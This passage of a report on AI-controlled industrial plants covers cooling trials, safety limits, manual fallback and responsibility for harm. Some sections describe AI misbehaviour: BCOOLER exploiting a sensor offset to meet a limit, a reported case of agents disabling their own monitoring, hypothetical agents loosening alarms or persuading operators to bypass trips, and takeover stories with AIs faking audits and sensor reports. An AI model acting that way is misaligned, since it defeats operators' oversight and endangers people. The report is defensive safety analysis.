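Unlike Simplex, the automatic switch acts after the AI has broken a limit, which is acceptable if the limits leave enough room for a brief breach to be harmless. The list also omits a safety system with its own sensors, although cooling equipment normally has protective cut-outs that work whatever the controller does.

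Gamble and Gao report that energy savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months as the AI gathered more data. In winter, for instance, it learned to make the water colder than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Google restricted the AI to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, even though this meant smaller savings. The 30% figure is relative to the data centres' past performance, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

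The BCOOLER trials, which DeepMind and Google ran with the building-controls company Trane, made a fairer comparison. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was already running near its maximum and the AI had fewer choices.

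*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these trials as two field experiments, not a broad or lasting deployment. It also will not count Google's own cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one by describing BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. For safety, the design matters more than whether it is called reinforcement learning. A learned model makes predictions, and a separate search picks an action within the limits.

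Google doesn't appear to have published how many of its data centres the AI controls today. It reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 units of energy on overheads such as cooling and power distribution for every 100 units used for computing. That is very efficient, but the figure doesn't show how much is due to the AI and how much to better buildings and equipment. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites Google's 2016 result, a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy, and that such figures are often hard to compare or apply to another site.

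A data centre is also a relatively low-risk place to try this. Conventional rules can run the cooling at any time, and as a last resort the owner can put the site in a safe state by switching off the computers that produce the heat. According to Google Cloud (2022), Google powered down part of a London site on 19 July 2022 to prevent damage after several redundant cooling systems failed at once in extreme heat. Customers lost service, and the last affected virtual machines took more than 35 hours to recover. Google attributed the failure to the cooling equipment and the weather, not to AI.

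### Technical standards

Engineers design protective systems such as the tank's trip according to functional safety standards, which were not written for learned models. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) acknowledges that mature standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report offers guidance rather than requirements on using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions for equipment that an AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions.

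The AI's classification depends partly on how close it is to the safety function. The hydrogen framework applies six usage levels, from A1 to D. At A1, the AI is part of the safety system and makes decisions automatically. An AI that decided when to close the tank's emergency steam valve would be at this level. At D, the AI is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function, as with the hydrogen predictor. An AI that chooses the tank's setpoint is harder to classify because it has no connection to the trip, but its mistakes could make the trip act more often.

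TR 5469 also explains why learned models fit badly into the usual process. Engineers normally write a specification and then check that the software meets it, but a learned model gets its behaviour from data. If the data contains few extreme conditions, the model may be wrong in those conditions, when safety depends on it. A model that keeps learning also moves away from the tested version. BCOOLER retrained every day, so a full test of Monday's model would not have covered Tuesday's. Fixed limits outside the model remain valid when the model changes, which is a strong argument for basing the safety case on them.

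ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a series called TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a related specification from 2024, TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe an AI, take control from it in time and verify that they can do so.

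### What operators need to see

Limits can keep the plant safe, but the AI can still make poor decisions within them, so operators need to notice when something is wrong. They can do this without following the AI's calculations if the display shows the AI's goals and predictions.

For the tank, a useful message might be "Lowering the setpoint to 57 °C to save steam. Steam use should fall by 7% within an hour." The operator may not know how the AI chose 57 °C, but can see an hour later whether steam use has fallen. If it has risen, the AI got something wrong. The forecast should come from the numbers the controller used, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match its reasons, as GPT-4o did when it cited historical data it didn't have.

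Disagreement between sensors is at least as informative as agreement. The display should flag when the tank's two thermocouples give different readings, because the operator might otherwise never compare them.

The NORCE research applies this to offshore drilling, where nobody can measure everything that happens in the well and several suppliers' systems work side by side. Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at NORCE, told Havtil that systems with different data and models may assess the same situation differently. Mihai wants software to detect and flag such conflicts automatically. For example, if more drilling fluid comes out of a well than went in, one supplier's system may attribute the difference to gas entering the well, while another attributes it to a faulty flow meter. If each shows only its own result on its own screen, the driller may see a confident answer and not learn that the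 other system's answer differs.

The information people need depends on their job. According to Mihai, operators need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while those in more supervisory roles need to understand its limitations. Too much information would be counterproductive.

The research illustrates these needs with three hypothetical scenarios. In one, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data and the driller can't see enough to intervene in time. In another, an AI manages well pressure while an operator supervises without seeing the basis for its decisions. In the third, a language model writes a faulty plan and its users don't understand the model's limits. The scenarios make a plausible case for better displays, but they don't test whether drillers with those displays catch more errors. The mixed results from nuclear control rooms suggest that owners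 should test this before relying on the displays.

### When the limits are wrong

All of this depends on the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the owner allows the plant to run, which engineers can get wrong. The managers of BCOOLER's buildings could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every rule in advance. One temperature limit turned out to be a nested formula with six other quantities, some of which managers could change.

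Several of the limits were too strict. Sometimes they contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. In other cases, they forbade things the old controller was doing. The team found these mistakes when the AI got stuck or when they compared its decisions with the old controller's, and worked with Trane to correct them. A limit that is too loose is harder to spot because the AI keeps running, the savings may even look better, and nobody has a reason to investigate until something breaks.

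Separate limits can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the liquid in the tank forms solids if it spends more than 45 minutes above 63 °C. At full flow it stays in the tank for about 30 minutes, so 65 °C is safe. At half flow it stays for an hour, which is safe at 60 °C. An AI that chooses 65 °C and half flow stays within both limits, but the solids may block the outlet.

Success can also create pressure to relax the limits. Gamble and Gao expected Google to widen the AI's operating range as the technology matured, to save more energy. But years of safe operation within the old limits are weak evidence that wider limits are safe, because the AI has never operated in the added range.

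### Faulty sensors and slow damage

A plant can violate a correct limit even when its sensor readings show that the AI is obeying it. In one of BCOOLER's buildings, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor in the shared pipe, and the limit of 45 °F applied to the main sensor. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was accurate instead, the water was 2 °F too warm while every check showed that the AI had obeyed the limit.

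In a building, that might make a few rooms stuffy, but in a reactor the same behaviour could remove a safety margin without anyone noticing. The Simplex rule for the buffer tank has the same weakness, because it allows for an error of 2 points and fails if the level sensor is wrong by 10. Luo and colleagues found sensors that drifted, jumped, gave impossible values or got stuck on one reading. A sensor stuck at 60% would show a steady level even as the tank overflowed. The safety system's own sensors should therefore be of a different type if possible, since two identical sensors in the same dirty liquid may drift together.

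Slow damage can happen without any reading crossing a limit. Turning a chiller on and off wears it out, so BCOOLER's rules allowed this no more than once every two hours. That still permits 12 starts a day, or 4,380 a year. At that rate, a chiller that could stand 10,000 starts would wear out in a little over two years without the AI ever breaking the rule. A limit on the total, such as 1,000 starts a year, would prevent this. For damage that is harder to count, such as corrosion, the owner has to schedule inspections.

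The team also didn't let the AI decide the order in which the chillers took turns. That order could change only every few weeks, and its purpose was to share the work evenly between them. BCOOLER's predictions covered only 15 minutes, so it couldn't judge the effect of a change. Not letting an AI make decisions whose effects it can't predict is a sensible rule for other plants too.

### Safeguards the AI can alter

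None of these protections works if the AI can switch it off. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents weakening the safeguards meant to monitor them.

BCOOLER could hardly have done this, because it could only send the buildings a set of 12 values. But a language-model agent with access to a plant's engineering software might, without intending harm, raise an alarm threshold to stop a nuisance alarm or widen a limit that prevents it from completing its task. Each change could look like routine maintenance in the records.

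The best protection is to make it impossible for the AI to change the plant's safeguards. The limits and the switching program can run on a separate controller that accepts only setpoints from the AI. A physical key can lock the safety system's logic, and records of the AI's actions can be kept on a computer it can't write to. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act lists built-in constraints that a system can't override as a possible oversight measure for high-risk AI.

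An AI agent that cannot bypass a trip could still ask a person to do it. Plants sometimes bypass trips briefly so that technicians can test or repair them, and an operator who receives a well-written request from a usually reliable AI may approve it. The person who approves a bypass should therefore confirm the reason at the equipment, and the bypass should expire automatically.

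## Can people take back control once they depend on the AI?

An off switch gives people control of a plant only if they can then run the plant themselves or shut it down safely. At ENEOS, operators can turn off the AI that moves the tower's valves. This was a dependable option in 2022 because the same operators had recently been doing the job by hand. It becomes less dependable each time one of them retires. Whether people can take over after years of relying on AI depends mostly on whether the owner has paid to keep them ready. Control of a whole economy may be harder to take back than control of a single plant, because keeping people ready costs money and competing companies have a reason to cut that expense.

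### What manual fallback takes

Manual fallback means running the plant by hand, or with simpler controls, when the AI is unavailable. At a tower like the one at ENEOS, it would take:

- controls that work without the AI, including instruments whose readings don't pass through the AI's software
- procedures that match the plant as it is now, with settings for any feed or product introduced since the AI took over
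- enough people on shift
- operators who have practised the job recently enough to do it well

The number of people needed is the easiest to work out. ENEOS operators used to adjust the tower every 15 minutes. If each adjustment takes three minutes, including a look at the trends, the tower needs 12 minutes of attention an hour, which one operator can easily manage. But if the owner has used the AI to give each operator five towers, the work takes the full 60 minutes and leaves no time for alarms, phone calls or anything else. An override switch on every tower would not help, because the operator could use only one or two of them at a time.

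Some plants don't need people who can run them without the AI. If a conventional backup controller can hold the process steady, people only have to supervise it. The heated tank can be shut down. A fish farm can't be shut down, so its owner needs people who can keep the water and oxygen flowing without the AI at any hour.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* reports that it affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries. The attack did not involve AI, but few other large companies have had to find out so suddenly how much of their work people could still do by hand.

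After the ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro, most of its factories could keep going for a while because production had no direct connection to the company's common IT platform, Hydro's head of information security explains in *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil). The attackers did not take over the machines, but the factories had lost their customer lists and order books. In BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019), Hydro's finance chief says the critical problem was finding each customer's order and the recipe for making it.

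How well a site managed depended on the business it was in:

- Hydro's power stations ran normally. Norwegian emergency rules require hydropower systems to be separate from a company's IT platform.
- Bauxite and alumina production, the smelters and the rolling mills stayed close to normal output, the last two with more manual work than usual.
- Extruded Solutions, which turns aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, had to stop many of its lines.

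Extruded Solutions was running at half its capacity two days after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). Hydro (2019) reported that its three largest units were at 70 to 80% on 26 March, while a fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) gives 80 to 85% for the three units and 40 to 50% for Building Systems. By 5 April the three units were at around 90%, though Hydro still reported many workarounds.

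Individual plants differed even more. The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium carried on almost as usual because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for printouts with customer data. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes workers in Portland, Oregon, operating machines by hand to fill particular orders, while production at a large plant in Hungary was offline. Briggs was writing for Microsoft, which Hydro had called in to help with the recovery.

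Paper orders were not enough where nobody knew how to run the equipment. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of media relations, told Havtil that some machines "had been so thoroughly automated" that no current employee had experience running them manually. Retired workers came back to help. Molland thinks the headlines about pensioners saving the company are exaggerated, but he also thinks Hydro had automated some factories too much and removed "a few too many buttons". The company concluded that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

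Most of the group worked without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro's *Presentation Q2 2019* (2019) estimated the cost for the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner, about three-quarters of it in Extruded Solutions. It also reported that operations had largely returned to normal by the end of June. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* estimated the cost for the full year at 650 to 750 million kroner, and Hydro now gives a total of about 800 million, or roughly $90 million at the exchange rate of the time. Insurance covered part of it. These totals don't separate the cost of working by hand from lost sales or the cost of rebuilding the computers.

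Hydro's factories had lost the information about what to make, but their automatic controllers still worked. A plant that lost its AI might instead have a full order book and nobody who knew which setpoints to use. Following the example of the printed binder, the plant could, at little cost, save the AI's recent settings every week, with the conditions in which it used them, somewhere that doesn't depend on the AI. Those settings would go out of date as the feed or the weather changed, but they would give the operators a starting point.

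Hydro also benefited from retirees who had once done the work by hand. A plant that has run on AI since it opened will have no such people to call. Plants that share a vendor may also lose their AI on the same day, as Hydro's sites lost their shared IT platform. They would then compete for the few specialists who could help.

### How quickly do skills fade?

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from aviation, where pilots also supervise automation that does most of the flying. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without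 a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If plant operators are similar, their ability to work out which valve to move may decline well before their ability to move it.

The most widely discussed study of AI and skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

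| Examinations without AI | Before the AI arrived | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of almost 28 years in the job. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The patients seen after the AI's introduction were also not obviously less likely to have adenomas. They were slightly younger, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

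*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the study was not randomised, so the result could instead reflect a change in the season, the mix of patients or some other trend between the two short periods. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI. The rate for advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, did not fall, although these were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

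Three months also seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by looking less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing things out. The result is the same for patients, but a habit might be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to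 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final share was almost the same as the first, so the less experienced doctors had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, which is close to the Polish result. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it.

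### From the clinic to the control room

An observational study of colonoscopy can show that unaided performance may drop even among veterans, and soon enough that an owner shouldn't wait years before checking, but it can't give a rate of skill loss for plant operators. The comparison probably understates the risk for operators in one respect, because the Polish doctors still did every examination themselves, with or without the AI's markings, while an operator whose AI moves the valves may not do the job at all for months. It may also overstate the risk, because spotting a small growth on a moving image takes continuous visual attention, whereas an operator taking over a slow process can stop, think and read the procedure.

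An owner could measure the effect directly. Before the AI goes live, each crew would take over the plant in a simulator, and the trainer would record how long they need to steady it and how much product they spoil. The crews would repeat the test every six months, alongside crews from a similar unit without AI. Without that comparison group, it would be as hard to rule out other causes as it was in the Polish study. Neither ENEOS nor Yokogawa appears to have published such results, although the tower would be a good place to start after more than four years of routine use.

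### What practice costs

Operators get the most realistic practice by running the real plant by hand. Suppose the AI saves €2,000 of steam a day, and five crews share the work in 12-hour shifts. If each crew runs the plant manually for one shift a month, the owner loses 60 hours of AI savings, worth €5,000, or about 8% of the month's total. Manual control for one hour of every shift, close to what Bainbridge proposed, would cost the same and give each crew the same 12 hours of practice a month.

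The choice between an hour of manual practice in every shift and a full manual shift depends on which skills fade. An hour in every shift keeps the routine familiar, but most hours are uneventful. A full shift is more likely to include a change of feed or a cold night, when the operator has to think ahead. With either option, the crew practises mainly in normal conditions, and a mistake could spoil product or trip the plant.

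Simulators let operators practise emergencies that nobody would deliberately cause in a real plant. Training 20 operators for four days a year, at €500 per operator per day, would cost €40,000 a year, plus the cost of the simulator and the engineers who keep it up to date. An owner whose AI learned by trial and error in a simulator already has part of what this training requires. But if that simulator misrepresents how the plant behaves near its limits, operators who train on it will learn the same mistake as the AI.

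Drills test things that individual practice doesn't, such as whether the phone list is current and whether anyone can find the printed procedures. Molland credits Hydro's cyberattack rehearsal and detailed plans with helping it mobilise quickly, but the company had not imagined an attack on this scale. Crews will perform better in a weekday morning drill with engineers standing by than in a real failure in the middle of a weekend night, so owners should hold some drills at night with only the normal crew and a supervisor ready to switch the AI back on.

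These costs are small for a plant that would otherwise stop for weeks. An owner who finds them too high could instead make a safe shutdown the fallback and plan for the lost production. But it makes little sense to count on manual operation in the safety case while cutting the staff and practice it requires.

### Competition between companies

Even a worthwhile fallback can disappear under competition, because the owner pays for it every year and rarely needs it. Suppose a company earns a profit of 5% of its revenue, or 4% if it maintains a full manual fallback. Once in 20 years, on average, its AI fails so badly that a company without a fallback loses 30% of a year's revenue. That loss averages 1.5% of revenue a year, so a fallback that prevents it is worth the 1% it costs. But a company without a fallback has a 60% chance of going ten years with no such failure. During that time it makes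 a quarter more profit than a rival that maintains one, and can use the money to cut prices or buy the rival.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, extends this kind of pressure to the whole economy in a series of stories about a "production web":

1. Software companies sell AI that manages businesses so well that managers hand over most of their work.
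2. Businesses that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade mostly with each other, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web.
4. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators find it hard to show any harm, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.
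5. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. It uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

In one version of Critch's scenario, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate as well, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind the others. The outcome is the same in each version, which is Critch's main point. If competition drives the process, correcting one company or one AI won't stop it, because another will take the same step. A remedy would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

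Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, describes a similar economy but focuses more on how people check it. At first, people can judge whether an AI's factory design is good. Later the designs become too complicated, so people judge them by results, such as profits, popular products and clean audits. Some AIs cheat. For example, one factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report with no matching revenue. People respond sensibly with more sensors, more audits and penalties for fraud discovered later.

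These measures work for years, but people can design new checks only for problems they can imagine. Meanwhile, automated factories come to make mostly parts for other automated factories, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI. Countries could still shut everything down together, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. In the end the machines take over the sensors themselves, and people receive only false reports that all is well. The heated tank's faulty thermocouple also gave a false reading, but here the AIs have learned to produce it.

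Neither story is a forecast. Christiano describes a world where making AI do what people want is harder than expected, but society handles AI more competently than expected. His story spans about three years, and he thinks it would be much less frightening if events moved more slowly, because people would have time to solve the problems.

In a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose control without any AI cheating or seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need weakens as AI takes over those roles. Refinery operators who can halt production by walking out have some influence over how the owner treats them, but they lose it once the refinery can run without them. A government that collects most of its taxes from automated companies has less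 reason to listen to voters than to those companies. Each loss makes the next harder to resist, because people with less economic power also have less say over the laws that might restore it.

### Would the companies still serve their owners?

Christiano doubts that competition alone could lead to Critch's ending. If every company's AI does what its owners want, companies may still automate completely, trade with other automated companies and invest as efficiently as possible, but the proceeds belong to the owners, who can spend them on food, homes and clean water. Competition pushes companies to produce a lot, but it doesn't determine what people do with the output. An AI chief executive that served its owners would also warn them if the economy was heading for disaster, since they would die too. Christiano therefore argues that if human interests disappear from the system, some AI must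 have failed to serve the people it worked for, and that preventing this failure should be the priority.

Critch replied that the warning might never come. A board may already have told its AI to act without consulting it, because rivals act too quickly for the board to meet first. Each board might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that did so alone would risk falling behind. The failure would be that the companies could not agree to slow down, since the AI would be following its instructions.

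Christiano and Critch also disagree about how large a competitive advantage comes from ignoring human needs. Christiano imagines an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and an owner who reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimates that the owner's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share falls by only about a third. Either way, the owner ends up thousands of times richer. Critch accepts that supporting people costs little in the long run, but thinks that ignoring their interests could bring a decisive advantage early on, while companies and countries are still racing to automate.

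Christiano's objection is convincing against the claim that efficient companies must end up starving their owners, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of dependence. Companies could serve their owners perfectly for decades while everyone forgot how to run a power station, and nobody would be able to take over when the AI first failed seriously. The objection also gives little reassurance to people who own no shares, or who live downstream of a plant whose owners don't mind polluting the river.

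### How fast could this happen?

Critch's stories assume that companies adopt the most efficient method quickly. A commenter on Critch's post objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They say existing institutions provide stability in the meantime but need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

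Industrial plants have fitted this view so far. ENEOS has used an AI to control its tower since 2022, yet most public examples of AI control cover one tower, one cooling system or one pilot project. MPC has also spread slowly, even though it works. A plant owner has to convince operators, insurers and regulators, and can often make changes only during a maintenance shutdown.

But people may not use the time that a slow transition gives them. Hydro's factories gradually lost their manual controls and the people who understood them, through efficiency improvements and retirements, and nobody had to deal with the consequences until the attack. Slower adoption might even make the loss harder to notice, because no single year's change would look alarming.

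Rules that apply to every competitor can help with this. Hydro's power stations escaped the attack because the law required separate systems, and no power company lost business to a rival that saved money by connecting them. A similar rule could require every operator of a critical plant to show each year that its staff can run or safely stop the plant without AI. This should be easier for electricity than for aluminium. Companies mostly sell electricity close to where they make it, but an aluminium producer that pays for the extra staff and practice has to compete with smelters in countries without such a rule.

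## Who is answerable when an AI-run plant does harm?

When an AI-managed plant harms someone, several people could usually have prevented it, and each of them owes the victims an explanation. The operator is often the most likely to get the blame, despite having had little power to prevent the harm. Some philosophers argue that a machine that learns can do harm for which nobody is responsible. This is possible but probably rare, because the people who build and buy an AI can often foresee the kind of harm it might do, even if they can't predict its next decision.

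### The contaminated batch

Suppose an indoor farm grows algae under lamps and sells them as a food powder. An AI proposes temperatures for the farm's eight reactors, and at 9 p.m. it suggests warming one from 25 °C to 32 °C for the night. The only operator on site sees a forecast of 8% more growth and approves the change with one click. The culture is warm by 11 p.m., and the farm harvests it at 7 a.m.

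The culture also contains a few harmful bacteria. At 25 °C they double every 96 minutes, so in eight hours they would grow from 10 per millilitre to 320. At 32 °C they double every 48 minutes and reach about 10,000 in the same time. The farm's limit is 1,000, but nobody tests this batch. The owner sells it, and 40 customers fall ill.

Two other companies had a part in this: the developer, which trained the AI, and the integrator, which installed it and connected it to the plant's equipment.

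| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The growth forecast, and that about 1,500 earlier proposals had caused no trouble | This one decision, though the farm required a written explanation for every rejection |
| Owner | One person watched all eight reactors at night, and the farm had gone from testing every batch to testing one in ten | Staffing, testing and the rule about rejections |
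| Integrator | The AI's permitted range, 15 to 35 °C, came from the reactor's manual and took no account of food safety | The range, and what the approval screen showed |
| Developer | The AI had learned from clean cultures and aimed only at growth, as a technical note to the integrator explained | The AI's goal, and whether it could propose temperatures missing from its training data |

The operator could have prevented the illness by rejecting the change, the owner by testing the batch, and either the developer or the integrator by capping the temperature at 26 °C. But the operator didn't know that the AI ignored bacteria, because the integrator never passed on the developer's note.

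### The responsibility gap

People can fairly hold someone responsible only for what that person could control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies this principle to machines. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it. An operating manual for a complicated machine divides responsibility between user and manufacturer in the same way, by describing how the machine will behave.

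Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. A lift that learns from the traffic in a building may keep an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the building's staff didn't choose it. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake doesn't show that the design was faulty. If nobody had enough control over the machine, blaming anyone would be unjust, and Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

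The farm's AI met its specification by keeping the temperature between 15 and 35 °C and making the algae grow faster. Under the traditional rule, responsibility would therefore pass from the manufacturer to the operator. But Matthias uses "operator" to mean whoever puts the machine into use, which at the farm is mainly the owner, not the person on the night shift.

Suppose the AI also retrained itself every day, as Google's BCOOLER did, so that the developer could not have predicted the jump to 32 °C. This would be the strongest case for a responsibility gap, but knowing that the AI could choose any temperature up to 35 °C and took no account of bacteria was enough to make the developer answerable. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may similarly be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

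Matthias's argument also depends on the claim that society can't do without these machines because simpler ones can't handle the tasks. If that were true, nobody could be at fault merely for using one. But an algae farm can hold its temperature with an ordinary controller. The owner chose the AI to get extra growth, and that choice is open to criticism like any other business decision.

Matthias is more convincing in arguing that people sometimes cannot supervise a machine, because it has information they lack or too many variables for anyone to control in real time. The computer that controls a nuclear power plant is one example. At the farm, the operator had hours to act but no bacterial count. The operator therefore had formal authority over the decision, through the click, but did not know enough to make it.

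### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. Elish's main industrial example is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

Early on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a blocked pipe at Three Mile Island accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from one of the reactors. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but the backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator to show that the valves were closed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away.

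The operators faced many alarms and had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water was left. Misleading readings convinced them there was too much, so they shut off pumps that were supplying it. More than a third of the core melted, although Elish notes that no deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the system and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish points to managers, who were further from the controls. They had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe, and they had workers test valves in a way that saved time and money.

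Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that "human error" usually refers to the person at the controls and leaves out the people who designed the controls or ran the company.

At the algae farm, the computer's record for that night reads "21:04, change approved by operator". The developer chose the AI's goal and the integrator copied the temperature range months earlier, so neither decision appears in the record. A journalist or manager who starts with that night's events will find only the operator's name.

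The farm's contract could make this worse by describing the AI as an adviser. Elish describes a similar problem with autopilots, which count as working correctly as long as they give the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests a better starting point, which is for an organisation to treat a system as if it were acting on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The farm's owner would then have had to ask what would happen if every proposal went through, and would have had a reason to keep testing every batch.

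Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the harm came to light slowly, so investigators had already found the fault, and because the technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned. The farm's operator couldn't see the bacteria either, and doctors might need weeks to connect the illness with the powder. But unlike the Therac-25, the farm's AI worked as designed, which makes it easier to blame the person who approved its proposal.

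Elish studied a few famous accidents and their coverage, mainly in American media, so the paper doesn't show how often operators take the blame or how courts treat them. An operator can also deserve some of the blame. If the farm's operator had smelled that the culture had gone bad and approved the change anyway, the poorly designed approval screen would only partly excuse the decision.

### Meaningful human control

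If clicking "approve" isn't enough to put a person in control, the farm needs a better test of control. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

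Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. A system can appear to do this while responding to something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually detected snow in the background. One can test for tracking by changing the relevant fact and checking whether the system's behaviour changes too. The classifier would have failed this test with a husky in the snow, which it would have labelled a wolf.

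The farm's customers need safe food, and the owner has good reason to want the same. The AI proposed 32 °C for a culture that contained bacteria, and it would have proposed the same temperature if there had been none. It therefore fails the tracking test, however well it predicts growth.

The farm could fix this without a better AI. A fixed rule could block any temperature above 26 °C unless a recent test had found the culture clean. The owner could also change the process around the AI, such as by adding a heating step after harvest to kill the bacteria. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely deal with cyclists.

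Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both parts of the condition:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- They understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

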